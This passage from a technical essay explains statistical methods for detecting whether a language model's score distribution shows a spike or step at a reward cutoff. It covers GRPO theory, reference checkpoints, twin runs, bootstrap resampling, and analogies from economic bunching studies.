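The gradual reward is 0.5 at the cutoff, about 0.12 ten points below it and about 0.88 ten points above. The density ratio is still exp(r(s)/β)/Z, so it also rises gradually. With exp(1/β) = 9, the ratio rises by only about 12 percent from half a point below the cutoff to half a point above, whereas with the step reward it rises ninefold.

In *SPHERE*, Guo, Murdock and colleagues (2026) trained a model to place the separate tracks of a music recording in three-dimensional sound, and scored each mix on six measures such as balance and spread. They used smooth bell-shaped and S-shaped curves worth 0.5 at the threshold, because a step at each threshold would have given a near miss the same zero as a complete failure, leaving the algorithm little to learn from.

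Before the reinforcement learning, though, they had trained the model to imitate mixes from a larger model, keeping only the 1,408 of 5,686 mixes that scored at least 0.5 on all six measures. The smooth reward would not create a jump at those thresholds, but imitating mixes selected with a hard cutoff could have. An analyst needs to know every stage of training before deciding that a model never had a thresholded reward.

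The choice is similar for scorers that add up separate checks. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) contrasts an all-pass reward, which is 1 only if every check succeeds, with a pass-rate reward, which equals the share of checks passed. With ten checks and exp(1/β) = 9, the all-pass reward makes the ratio nine times as large at ten passes as at nine. The pass-rate reward multiplies the ratio by about 1.25 for each additional check passed, including the tenth.

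Noise in the scorer can turn a step into a smooth reward. Suppose a judging model's marks for the same report vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. A report whose average mark is c will pass about half the time, and one whose average is 5 points lower will pass about 16 percent of the time. Training responds to these average rewards, which change gradually with the quality of the report. When the analyst rescores the trained model's reports, the noise spreads their scores across the cutoff again. The density ratio then rises smoothly through c, and a test that compares only adjacent scores may find nothing.

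A threshold on noisy scores can also favor erratic behavior. Russo illustrates this with 100 options. One reliably gives about 0.9, and the other 99 average 0.5 but often give results near 0 or 1. A moderately high threshold selects the reliable option, but a threshold set too high selects erratic options that occasionally score near 1, and average performance falls. Favoring erratic options would put extra outputs far above the normal range of scores rather than in a narrow spike.

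A penalty on each point also changes the density ratio under smooth rewards. If the penalty is 0.02 per point under the S-shaped reward above, reward minus penalty is highest about 10 points above the cutoff c. The density ratio has a rounded hump there, so an analyst looking for a spike at c would be looking in the wrong place.

### What actual algorithms do

The formula describes the optimum, which real training does not reach. Much of the recent theory concerns Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model. For each prompt, GRPO generates a group of outputs, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. With a 0/1 reward and a current pass rate of p, a passing output gets a normalized reward of √((1 − p)/p) and a failing one gets −√(p/(1 − p)).

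Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the result of repeating this procedure with a KL penalty. Each round still multiplies all passing outputs for a prompt by one factor and all failing outputs by another, so the flat step survives. Its height is now

exp(1 / (β√(p(1 − p))))

if one ignores a small constant that prevents division by zero. The exponent is 2/β for a prompt that the current model passes half the time and 3.3/β at a pass rate of 10 or 90 percent. The jump therefore differs between prompts even though β is the same for all of them. The derivation leaves out clipping, a limit on the size of each update that GRPO normally includes, and assumes that the model can represent any distribution.

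Mroueh tested the theory on a small Qwen model and a set of school mathematics problems, with β = 0.1. The success rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 21 to 37.5 percent after one pass through the training data. With this β, the step should be at least exp(20), or nearly 500 million, so almost every output should eventually pass on any prompt that the reference model sometimes solved. The success rate may have fallen short partly because the reference model never solved some of the questions, and the test questions were not the ones used in training. Even so, the result suggests that β alone is a poor guide to the size of the jump an analyst will find. The odds ratio of the measured pass rates is a better guide.

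Training that stops early also affects prompts unequally. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates that GRPO in effect weights each prompt by √(p(1 − p)), where p is its pass rate. The weight is 0.5 at a pass rate of 50 percent and about 0.1 at 1 percent. The hardest prompts therefore get the least weight during training, although they have the largest multipliers at the optimum and contribute most to the pooled peak. Early in training, the peak should be smaller than the formula for the optimum predicts.

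A more troublesome departure, in the flat part above the cutoff, can arise when developers omit the KL penalty, as Guo and colleagues did. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied GRPO without the penalty, grouping outputs into recurring types of solution. In their model, failing types die out, and the passing type that was most common at the start eventually takes over. Random errors in the pass/fail verdict only slow this down, as long as good outputs still pass more often than bad ones.

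A KL penalty does not necessarily prevent such a collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure toward collapse to maximizing average reward, which the penalty only opposes. Dymetman shows this with a toy model that writes sequences of three symbols. Of the 27 possible sequences, 9 pass. The toy model is too simple to represent the filtered model. When 1/β is 5, it puts 97 percent of its probability on three passing sequences, while the filtered model would give about 49 percent to the other six. When 1/β is 10, the toy model puts 97 percent on just one passing sequence.

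This weakens the prediction that a heap at c grows only as much as its neighbors above. If a model comes to produce mostly one stock report that scores exactly c, the heap will grow more than the other bars even if nothing penalizes higher scores. This resembles sharpening, in which training further increases whatever was already common, at every score. The heap's height doesn't show whether this will happen, because the heap may consist of many different reports, none common enough to become the stock report. Reading the reports at c should show whether they are near-copies.

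### Scores out of the reference model's reach

The formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so an output with zero probability under that model still has zero probability after training. Language models assign at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so in practice the limit comes from sampling. With 16 outputs per prompt, the group size in Mroueh's experiment, a prompt with a pass rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce a passing output in only about one group in 625. In every other group, all the rewards are equal and provide no learning signal for GRPO.

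Clay and colleagues trained models to produce a particular movie quotation and rewarded only the complete quotation. A model that initially produced it in 3.52 percent of attempts reached 99.9 percent. One that started at 0.48 percent reached 10 percent, one that started at 0.31 percent reached 0.71 percent, and those that started at zero stayed there. Because these were different models, their starting rates may not fully explain the differences. A thresholded reward can therefore leave the score distribution almost unchanged if the cutoff is too far above what the model can do, so a reward may have had a threshold even if the scores have no spike.

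Partial credit can get a model past this barrier. On one problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, Clay and colleagues' model initially succeeded about 4 percent of the time. Rewarding only the final answer raised that rate to 10.2 percent, while giving credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92.2 percent. The researchers had designed those steps for this one problem, and a version of the model previously trained to avoid the answer still never reached it. When partial credit works, the trained model may reach scores that never occur in a sample from the reference model. The density ratio then has a zero in its denominator, so the analyst can calculate it only for prompts where the reference model sometimes reaches those scores.

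## Comparing the trained model with a reference model at the same cutoff

The reference-model test compares the trained model with an earlier one. The most obvious choice is the checkpoint saved just before training on the thresholded reward began.

### Sampling and scoring

The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix a list of prompts before generating anything, and use it for both models.
2. Draw the same number of outputs per prompt from each model, with the same sampling settings.
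3. Remove anything that identifies the model, shuffle all the outputs together, and score them with one frozen copy of the scorer that supplied the training reward.
4. Count outputs without a valid score in a category of their own.
5. Compute the local ratio R(c) for each model.
6. Compare the two ratios and estimate how much the result would vary with different prompts.

If w is the length of the window, the local ratio is

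R(c) = (outputs scoring from c up to but not including c + w) / (outputs scoring from c − w up to but not including c)

For whole-number marks, a cutoff of 80 and a window w of one point, the ratio is the count at 80 divided by the count at 79. The analyst should choose w before looking at the trained model's scores, to avoid the temptation to pick the window with the most striking result.

Temperature matters most among the sampling settings. It controls how random a model's choices are, and a lower temperature makes common outputs more common. If the analyst ran the trained model at 0.7 and the reference model at 1.0, heaps in the reference model's scores could be larger in the trained model's scores even if the two models were identical. Length limits also need checking, since a limit that rarely affects one model may cut off many of the other's reports.

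The same version of the scorer has to score both models' reports, because even a new release of the same judging model can give identical reports different scores. Scores saved during training are usable only if that version produced them.

Invalid outputs include unfinished reports and reports for which the judge returned no readable mark. Suppose each model writes 10,000 reports, of which 300 score 80. The reference model has 2,000 invalid reports and the trained model has 200. If the analyst drops the invalid reports, the share at 80 is 3.75 percent for the reference model and 3.06 percent for the trained model, so scores of 80 seem to have become rarer. Keeping the invalid reports in the total gives 3 percent for both. The local ratio avoids this problem because its two counts come from the same model, so the total cancels out. Recording invalid outputs as zeros would be worse than either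 dropping them or keeping them in the total, because it mixes formatting failures with bad reports.

New York's high-school exit exams, the Regents, illustrate why the scorer should not know who wrote an output. The exams are marked from 0 to 100, with important pass marks at 55 and 65. For most of the period that Dee, Dobbie and colleagues studied in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (2019), teachers graded the exams of students at their own school. The rules also required math and science exams with marks from 60 to 64 to be graded a second time. Between 2004 and 2010, teachers raised more than 40 percent of the core-subject marks that would have been just below a pass mark, or about 6 percent of all marks.

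In 2011 the state told schools to stop regrading exams that had narrowly failed, and manipulation fell by about 80 percent. In 2012 it moved grading to central locations, where teachers from other schools marked the exams, and manipulation disappeared. The spike therefore came from the graders. Students still needed 65 for the standard diploma, so they had as much reason to pass as before, and they could not see the charts that convert points into final marks, which made it practically impossible for them to aim at exactly 65.

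The reference-model test reverses this design by keeping the scorer the same and changing the model. The Regents results still suggest that the judge should not see which model wrote a report, and that reports just below the cutoff should not be rescored. A developer who rescores every report between 75 and 79 and keeps the higher mark will create a spike at 80 even without any training.

Dee and colleagues used only each student's first attempt at an exam, because retaking an exam until one passes creates bunching at the pass mark. The charts that converted points to marks made some marks impossible. On some exams nobody could score exactly 65, so the lowest passing mark was 66. In math and science, spikes were also expected at marks that several point totals converted to. An analyst should likewise list the possible scores first and start the upper window at the lowest one that earns the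 reward.

### Excess counts, local ratios and density ratios

Analysts commonly compare the models in three ways. They can subtract the reference model's excess at the cutoff from the trained model's, divide the trained model's R(c) by the reference model's, or calculate the density ratio D(s) for every score.

Different ways of comparing the trained model with the reference model can give very different answers. Suppose the reference model writes 10,000 reports, of which 100 score 79, 300 score 80 and 100 score 81, because the judge tends to give 80. The table compares this reference model with three possible trained models, each of which also writes 10,000 reports. The excess at 80 is measured against an expected count, which is the average of the counts at 79 and 81.

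| What training did | Reports at 79 | Reports at 80 | Reports at 81 | Rise in excess at 80 | Ratio of R | Density ratio at 79, 80 and 81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made all scores near 80 more common | 300 | 900 | 300 | 400 | 1 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Made every passing score more common | 50 | 900 | 300 | 525 | 6 | 0.5, 3, 3 |
| Added reports only at 80 | 100 | 900 | 100 | 600 | 3 | 1, 3, 1 |

All three trained models have 900 reports at 80. In the first case, general improvement tripled the number of reports at each of the three scores, as might happen if most of the reference model's reports scored in the 60s. Subtraction attributes 400 reports to the reward even though nothing unusual happened at the cutoff, because tripling every count also triples the judge's heap. The ratio of R is 1 because the counts at 79 and 80 grew by the same factor.

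Subtraction has the same problem in the second case, where the density ratio is the step that theory predicts for a thresholded reward. The heap at 80 has grown only in proportion to the other passing scores, yet the excess has risen by 525. The ratio of R is 6, the height of the step, and would be the same if the judge had no preference for 80.

However, the ratio of R can't distinguish a step from a spike. It is higher in the second case than in the third, although only the third model favors 80 over 81. The reason is that

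(trained R) / (reference R) = (density ratio at the cutoff) / (density ratio just below it)

so the comparison ignores everything above the upper window. To separate the two, the analyst can also divide the density ratio at the cutoff by the density ratio just above it. This gives 1 for the step and 3 for the added spike.

In other cases, subtraction is right and the ratio is wrong. Suppose the judge gives 200 reports a default mark of 80 because it can't assess their topics, whichever model wrote them. The reference model has these 200 plus 100 ordinary reports at 80, and 100 ordinary reports at 79. If general improvement triples the number of ordinary reports at each mark, the trained model will have 500 reports at 80 and 300 at 79. The excess stays at 200, but R falls from 3 to 1.7, which could hide a real effect of the reward. The analyst can look for such a heap by reading the reports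 at 80 and checking whether the same prompts produce it in both models.

Training can also change R by changing the slope of the score distribution at the cutoff. If a model's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, the curve is falling at a cutoff of 80. If training raises the average to 85, the curve is rising there. With a one-point window, this shift raises R from 0.91 to 1.06, a factor of 1.16. With a five-point window, it raises R from 0.63 to 1.31, a factor of 2.1, even though neither distribution has a jump. Shorter windows reduce this effect but contain fewer outputs. A five-point window also has an advantage, because each half contains exactly one multiple of 5. The analyst can report results for both windows.

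The density ratio is the most informative measure and the easiest to misread. A ratio of 2 at the cutoff means little by itself. If half of the reference model's reports were hopeless and training replaced them with ordinary ones, the ratio could be 2 at every score that ordinary reports receive. The ratio is also unstable where there are few reports, since 8 reports against 2 gives a ratio of 4. Pooling easy and hard prompts can create a peak at the cutoff, so the analyst should calculate the ratio separately for groups of prompts with similar reference pass rates.

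### Baselines from other days and other groups

Economists have used comparison distributions similarly. Kuhn and Yu (2021), in *Kinks as Goals*, studied 103 shops run by a Chinese menswear company, whose sales teams earned a bonus and a higher commission rate if they reached a monthly target. The commission rate rose again at 1.3 and 1.6 times the target, but without a bonus. A team that falls short can still catch up until the last day of the month, when that day's sales determine whether it reaches the target, so the earlier days provide a baseline.

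Kuhn and Yu divided daily sales into $100 bins. For each shop and day of the week, they estimated how often sales fell into each bin, adjusting for major holidays. They then measured how much more often sales fell into a bin when it contained a threshold that mattered that day. A threshold mattered only on the last day of the month, and only if it was less than three typical days' sales away. They call this a difference in density differences. The method does not require a smooth distribution, because each bin has its own baseline.

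At the first threshold, the bonus target, the probability of landing in the threshold's bin rose by 9.2 percentage points from a baseline of 10.3 percent. It rose by 11.4 points from 7.7 percent at the second threshold and by 14.9 points from 5.9 percent at the third. Here too, the comparison between thresholds depends on whether we subtract the baseline or divide by it. By subtraction, the effect at the third threshold is about 1.6 times as large as at the first. By division, the probability is 3.5 times its baseline at the third threshold and 1.9 times at the first.

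The baseline made a large difference. When Kuhn and Yu treated all of a shop's bins as equally likely and left out the controls for weekdays and holidays, the estimate at the bonus target was 17.1 points instead of 9.2. When they applied the smooth-curve method to 1,143 monthly totals, they found bunching at the first two thresholds but not at the third, perhaps partly because monthly totals are less informative than daily sales.

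In the daily sales data, the bin at the bonus target and the five above it gained 19.4 percentage points of probability. Of these, 6.9 came from the five bins just below the target and 10.3 from bins more than $500 below it. If a thresholded reward acts in the same way, most of the additional reports at 80 may come from well below 79. The absence of a dip at 79 therefore does not rule out an effect of the reward.

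For language models, prompts take the place of shops. Ideally, each prompt would have its own baseline distribution from the reference model, but 20 outputs are too few to fill a histogram of 100 marks. It is more practical to use one baseline for each group of similar prompts.

A baseline can be useful even if it doesn't match exactly. Lu, Wang and Xie (2026), in *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching*, studied a Chinese health insurance program for rural and non-employed residents. In 2012 the program stopped reimbursing outpatient care once a patient's eligible spending for the year reached 800 yuan, and many patients' spending ended up at that amount. A separate program for urban employees had much higher caps, and its distribution was smooth at 800. The two groups differ in many ways, so Lu and colleagues borrowed only the shape of the employees' distribution. They assumed that without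 the cap

h_F(x) − h_P(x) = a + bx

where h_F(x) is the height of the residents' distribution at spending x and h_P(x) that of the employees'. The gap between the two may therefore have any level and slope, but it must not have a bump or bend of its own near the cap. They estimated a and b from spending between 420 and 760 yuan, where the cap should have no effect, and extended the relationship past 800. Among patients who cut their spending to the cap, those who cut most would otherwise have spent 174 yuan more, with a standard error of 3.1. Six ways of fitting the curves gave estimates between 174 and 198 yuan.

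This method needs a range of scores that the threshold does not affect. For a thresholded reward, the range below the cutoff is a poor choice because training moves outputs out of it. The analyst could instead fit a straight line to the logarithm of the density ratio above the cutoff, leaving out the first few points, and extend the line down to c. If the logarithm of the density ratio at c is well above this line, the model produces disproportionately many narrow passes.

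Pooling prompts can also mislead the analyst in this comparison. In the earlier example with equal numbers of hard and easy prompts, the density ratio was 1.38 at ten points above the cutoff and 1.95 at five points above. Extending a line through the logarithms of these two ratios gives a predicted ratio of 2.76 at the cutoff, but the actual ratio is 3.05. The analyst would find an excess of 11 percent even though no prompt had a spike.

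Goff provides a more general way to judge a reference distribution. The analyst plots each percentile of one distribution against the same percentile of the other. If this quantile-quantile plot is a straight line, one distribution is a shifted and stretched copy of the other, so an assumption about the shape of the reference distribution carries over to the hidden part of the other. Goff favors the assumption that log F and log(1 − F) both curve downward, where F(y) is the share of people with incomes up to y. This rules out very abrupt rises and falls in the distribution.

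Goff compared incomes from 1975 to 1978, when the Earned Income Tax Credit had a kink at $4,000, with incomes from 1974, the year before the credit began. The plot of this comparison was close to a straight line between about $2,500 and $6,000, and the 1974 distribution passed a statistical test of the shape assumption. Under that assumption, the average elasticity of self-employed filers with two or more children was between 0.27 and 0.58 in data from 1995 to 2004, while Saez's method gave a single value of 0.53. Even a good reference distribution may therefore leave a wide range of estimates.

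The result requires continuous distributions, which is a serious limitation for scores. If training made every report five points better, a straight quantile-quantile plot would imply that the reference model's heap at 80 had moved to 85. But a judge that often gives 80 will keep doing so. Goff saw a similar problem in Kleven and Waseem's data from Pakistan, where the test rejected the shape assumption and the jagged histogram may reflect rounding. When scores have heaps, it is therefore better to compare the two models at the same score than at the same percentile.

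### Tests for whole-number scores

McCrary's test for a jump does not work well on whole-number marks. No report scores between 79 and 80, so the test has to estimate the height of the distribution just below the cutoff by extending a line from 79 and lower marks. If the distribution is curved, this introduces a small error. A larger sample would solve the problem if scores were continuous, because the analyst could use reports closer to the cutoff. But the nearest whole mark below the cutoff is always 79, so the error remains while the reported margin of error shrinks, and a large enough sample will produce a statistically significant jump where there is none. This matters in practice for language models, which can easily generate hundreds of thousands of outputs.

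Frandsen (2017) developed a test for data of this kind in *Party Bias in Union Representation Elections*. If the heights of the bars satisfy a smoothness condition, the count at the threshold follows a known conditional distribution, so the analyst can check whether the actual count is too high or too low. Using this test, Frandsen found evidence that close union elections were manipulated in favor of employers when Republicans controlled the National Labor Relations Board, which oversees these elections, and in favor of unions at other times. This reversal makes the finding more convincing, because a quirk of vote counting would not depend on which party controlled the board.

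The simplest form of this idea assumes that the heights of the bars at 79, 80 and 81 lie on a straight line. The middle bar's height is then the average of the other two, so one third of the reports with these marks should score 80. If these n reports are independent, the number at 80 follows a binomial distribution with mean n/3 and standard deviation √(2n/9).

The reference model in the table above has 500 reports at these three marks. The expected number at 80 is 167, with a standard deviation of about 10.5, but the actual number is 300. The model fails the test by more than 12 standard deviations although it has never trained on the thresholded reward. A test designed for whole numbers accounts for the missing values between 79 and 80, but it still flags a heap as manipulation.

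The analyst can avoid the smoothness condition by comparing the two models directly. Of the reference model's reports that score 79, 80 or 81, 60 percent score 80. The trained model's share is also 60 percent after general improvement, but 72 percent after the step and 82 percent after the added spike. If training multiplies all three counts by the same factor, the share stays the same, however tall the original heap was. But the usual significance test for a difference between two percentages isn't suitable, because it treats every report as independent.

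### Resampling whole prompts

Outputs from the same prompt tend to have similar scores. If a prompt reliably leads a model to write almost the same report, all 20 outputs may score 80. Those 20 scores provide little more information than one, so counting them as 20 independent observations makes the result look more certain than it is.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives the size of the problem. If there are m outputs per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between two outputs of the same prompt in whether they score 80, the variance of the estimated share at 80 is larger by a factor of

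1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 500 prompts, 20 outputs each and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the 10,000 outputs are equivalent to about 3,450 independent ones. Raising m to 100 would produce 50,000 outputs but increase the effective number only to about 4,600. Doubling the number of prompts while keeping m at 20 would produce only 20,000 outputs but increase the effective number to about 6,900. New prompts are therefore usually a better use of computing power than more outputs from the old ones.

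The analyst can allow for this with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing data. For 500 prompts, each round has four steps:

1. Draw 500 prompts at random from the list, allowing repeats.
2. For each drawn prompt, include all of its outputs from both models.
3. Add up the counts and recalculate R(c) for each model.
4. Record log(trained R) − log(reference R).

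After perhaps 2,000 rounds, the middle 95 percent of the recorded values give a confidence interval. Lu and colleagues also recommend resampling whole independent units when observations are clustered. They resample the two groups separately if the groups come from different populations, but here both models answer the same prompts. Keeping both models' outputs for each prompt together partly cancels out differences in prompt difficulty.

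For independent outputs, the standard error of the log ratio can also be approximated by the square root of 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + 1/n₃ + 1/n₄, where the n's are the four counts in the two local ratios. After general improvement, the counts in the table are 900, 300, 300 and 100, which give a standard error of 0.13 and a 95 percent interval for the ratio of R from 0.77 to 1.30. If clustering increases the variance by a factor of 2.9, the interval runs from 0.64 to 1.56. More than half of the variance comes from the 100 reference reports at 79, so the reference model needs at least as many outputs as the trained one.

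Kuhn and Yu had the same problem with days from the same shop. A day's sales can fall into only one bin, so a higher count in one bin means a lower count in another, and a good week can affect several days in a row. Kuhn and Yu's standard errors allow for any correlation within a shop. They also repeated the analysis leaving out each shop in turn, and the main estimates stayed similar. Leaving out one prompt at a time would similarly show whether a single unusual task accounts for the spike.

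### The training run that nobody observed

A confidence interval covers only the chance variation between prompts and outputs. The comparison also depends on how the model would have changed if the developer had continued training without a threshold in the reward. Let R* be the local ratio at c that this hypothetical model would have. Then

log(trained R) − log(reference R) = [log(trained R) − log R*] + [log R* − log(reference R)]

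The first bracket is the effect of the threshold, and the second is the change that would have happened anyway. The data provide only their sum. Attributing the whole sum to the threshold assumes that the second bracket is zero, meaning that the rest of training would have changed the counts just above and just below c by the same factor. Subtraction instead assumes that the number of excess reports would have stayed the same. A method like that of Lu and colleagues makes the weaker assumption that the local shape would have stayed the same apart from its level and slope.

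The assumption can fail in several ways. The change of slope calculated above makes the second bracket about 0.15 for a one-point window, too small to explain a tripling of R. A second reward introduced at the same time could have a larger effect, for example by teaching the model a report format that the judge usually scores at exactly 80.

Sharpening alone can account for the whole result. Suppose training squares the share of reports at each score and then rescales the shares to add up to one. The reference model's counts of 100, 300 and 100 are in the ratio 1 : 3 : 1, and squaring makes this 1 : 9 : 1, which matches the counts of 100, 900 and 100 in the last row of the table, where training seemed to have added reports only at the cutoff. The analyst cannot distinguish the two explanations using the ratio of R or the density ratio at these three scores. But sharpening should also enlarge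 the judge's heaps at 70 and 90, so the analyst can use the change in R at those scores to estimate how much of the change at 80 to discount.

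## Choosing the reference checkpoint

Anything that changed between the reference model and the trained model can end up in the comparison, whether or not the thresholded reward caused it. A developer usually has three earlier versions to choose from, and can make a fourth reference by training again:

- The base model has only learned to continue text.
- The instruction-tuned model has also trained on example answers, and often on people's preferences between answers.
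- The last checkpoint before the thresholded reward has been through every earlier stage of training.
- A twin run starts from a second copy of that last checkpoint. The developer trains it in the same way and for just as long, but with a reward that does not jump at c.

The choice of reference checkpoint can greatly change the result. In an example with invented values, the trained model's local ratio R is 9 at a pass mark of 80.

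| Reference | Its R at 80 | Trained R divided by it | What else differs from the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.5 | 6 | Format, style, instruction-following and all reinforcement learning |
| Instruction-tuned model | 2.25 | 4 | Any later stages before the final one, and the final stage |
| Last checkpoint | 3 | 3 | Everything else in the final stage |
| Twin run | 6 | 1.5 | Chance, and side effects of the substitute reward |

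If one judge scores all the reports, its tendency to give scores of 80 and any quirks of the score formula apply to every model in the table. But if the base model is the reference, little else stays constant, and it may write too few reports that would score near 80 for the judge's spike there to show.

The last checkpoint is the best of the existing versions because it shares all the training before the final stage. But the final stage usually includes more than a reward jump. The developer may add new prompts or a length penalty at the same time, and reinforcement learning has its own effects. The twin run includes all of this except the reward jump at 80. In the example, it reaches an R of 6, so the jump accounts for a factor of 1.5, not 3.

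### Heaps that grow without a cutoff

Sharpening is probably the main source of false alarms. In the earlier example, squaring the share of reports at each score tripled a heap's R. If training raises the shares to any power α greater than 1, then with a one-point window

log(new R) = α × log(old R)

Where there is no heap, R is 1 and stays at 1. A milder α of 1.5 raises an R of 3 to 5.2.

The formula is a simplification, because training changes the probabilities of whole reports. Suppose that on one prompt 300 different reports score 80, each with a probability of 0.001, and a single report with a probability of 0.1 scores 79, so R is 3. Squaring each report's probability gives the 80s a combined weight of 0.0003 and the 79 a weight of 0.01, which lowers R to 0.03. Sharpening enlarges a heap only if it contains some of the model's most common reports.

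Heaps also appear in the scores that models give. In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four pairs of models, from the Gemma, Mistral, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 families, rate translations, grammar corrections and the difficulty of words from 0 to 9. Each pair had a base model and its aligned version, which the developer had tuned to follow instructions and suit human preferences. The base models' ratings varied, while the aligned models' ratings gathered heavily around 8. The experiment involved no reward for reaching any score.

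Sato and colleagues measured the concentration using kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve and rises when most results sit in a narrow peak and a few lie far away. For English-to-German translations, Gemma's kurtosis rose from 0.27 to 128.17 and Mistral's from 0.41 to 52.92. Human ratings of the same translations had a kurtosis of 1.48.

In other comparisons, kurtosis changed little or fell. For Russian-to-English, Qwen's went from 1.81 to 1.80, and for Estonian-to-English, Llama's fell from 0.98 to −1.09. Across all seven language pairs, kurtosis rose in 15 of the 28 comparisons and fell in 13. For grammar corrections, it rose in all 12.

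The method may explain some of this. Sato and colleagues averaged ten answers to get each rating. If a base model answers almost at random, such averages roughly form a bell curve whatever numbers the model prefers. Sato and colleagues themselves suggest that weak instruction-following may explain why the base models seemed unbiased. A fall in kurtosis also does not rule out heaps, since a judge that gave only 2s and 8s, in equal numbers, would have a kurtosis of −2.

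These models were giving scores, and the reference-model test is about models that receive them, so the finding applies directly only when the model in training also scores its own work. Still, a heap can evidently grow between a base model and its aligned version even without a cutoff, which makes the base model a risky reference.

Reinforcement learning also makes what models write less varied. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, using GRPO and a reward model that gave continuous scores with no cutoff. During training, entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its choices, fell steadily for the first word or word fragment of each answer. Sampled answers also became more alike in meaning and style.

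The concentration may be uneven. After Tomihari split the training data by reward and trained for one pass, average entropy was 1.52 for the high-reward group and 2.44 for the low-reward group. Tomihari concludes that the model mainly became more confident on high-reward samples rather than sharpening uniformly. The evidence is only suggestive, because the values vary widely within each group and the two groups may have differed from the start. If the conclusion is right, heaps at high scores will grow more than heaps at low scores even without a cutoff. The growth of a heap at 70 may therefore underestimate how much the heap at 80 would have grown anyway.

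### Gains from random rewards

An experiment with meaningless rewards shows how much a model can change for reasons unrelated to what the developer rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and several rewards, then tested it on the 500-problem MATH-500 benchmark.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
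|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Training with the correct-answer reward raised the model's score 29.1 points above its starting checkpoint. Training with random rewards raised it 21.4 points, so using that run as the reference leaves 7.7 points to credit to the correct-answer reward. The result depended heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from the random and wrong-answer rewards, or got worse.

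In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from coin-toss rewards to GRPO's limit on the size of each update. This limit can amplify habits that are already common, even when the reward carries no information. One such habit, reasoning in Python code without running it, rose from 65 percent of answers to over 90 percent.

Using code more often cannot explain the whole gain if the accuracy of answers with code stayed the same. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9 percent of the time and those without it 28.0 percent, and overall accuracy was about 49.4 percent. Using code in every answer would therefore have added only 11.5 points.

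Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offered a different explanation, that Qwen had already seen the test problems. They gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly 54.6 percent of the time and answered 53.6 percent of the truncated problems correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. Neither model could complete any problem from a more recent set.

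Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They concluded that the earlier result was mainly due to contamination, the presence of test problems in the training data.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memory explanation and hypothesizes that spurious rewards switch Qwen from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that the known contamination is limited to evaluation sets such as MATH-500, and argues that random rewards mainly change how varied a model's outputs are. A review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and update limits.

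Contamination does not explain all gains from random rewards. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found large gains from such rewards on newly generated problems, which no model could have memorized. They used OLMo-2, whose developer publishes many intermediate checkpoints. The gains appeared once the model had entered mid-training, a late phase of pre-training that adds selected, task-focused data.

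An analyst can use a twin run without resolving this dispute, because any change that training on the same prompts would cause regardless of the reward will also appear in the twin.

### Designing a twin run

The twin has to start from exactly the same checkpoint. Mao and colleagues trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints, 16 times each, on identical saved answers and random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of pre-training and the other from shortly after the start of mid-training. With one set of answers, accuracy rose by an average of 0.6 points for the earlier checkpoint and 4.5 for the later one. With another set, the average gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points.

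The training prompts must match as well. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, and its mathematics scores improved. When they trained it on 10,000 varied chat prompts instead, it barely improved on one mathematics benchmark and got worse on another.

An OLMo 3 model reacted differently. When it was trained on 100 mathematics prompts, its outputs became slightly more concentrated, but its score on a school mathematics benchmark fell from 86 percent to about 32 percent. When it was trained on 10,000 mixed prompts, its outputs became more random and all its benchmark scores collapsed. The outputs of a twin trained on other prompts could therefore be more or less concentrated than the trained model's for reasons unrelated to the cutoff.

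The substitute reward is harder to choose. A random reward keeps the algorithm, prompts and number of steps the same, but it doesn't train the reference model to write better reports. If the thresholded reward improved the reports generally, the two models' scores will differ even far from the cutoff.

A reward that rises linearly with the score is usually better. It encourages improvement without a jump, and under the standard formula it hardly affects R. For example, if scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, a linear reward strong enough to raise the average by 5 points multiplies R by only about 1.05 with a one-point window.

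A linear reward is higher for a 97 than for an 80, while the thresholded reward is the same for both. The twin may therefore learn to write longer or more ambitious reports, and part of the difference at 80 will then come from this extra incentive. To reduce the problem, the developer can compare checkpoints from the two runs that have the same pass rate instead of the same number of steps. Any length penalty should stay in both runs.

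One twin checkpoint may not be enough, because results can vary widely between runs. The 16 random-reward runs gained 4.5 points on average, but the best one took the model from 13.5 to 80 percent. Random rewards may produce unusually erratic results, but any reinforcement learning run depends partly on which outputs the model happens to sample.

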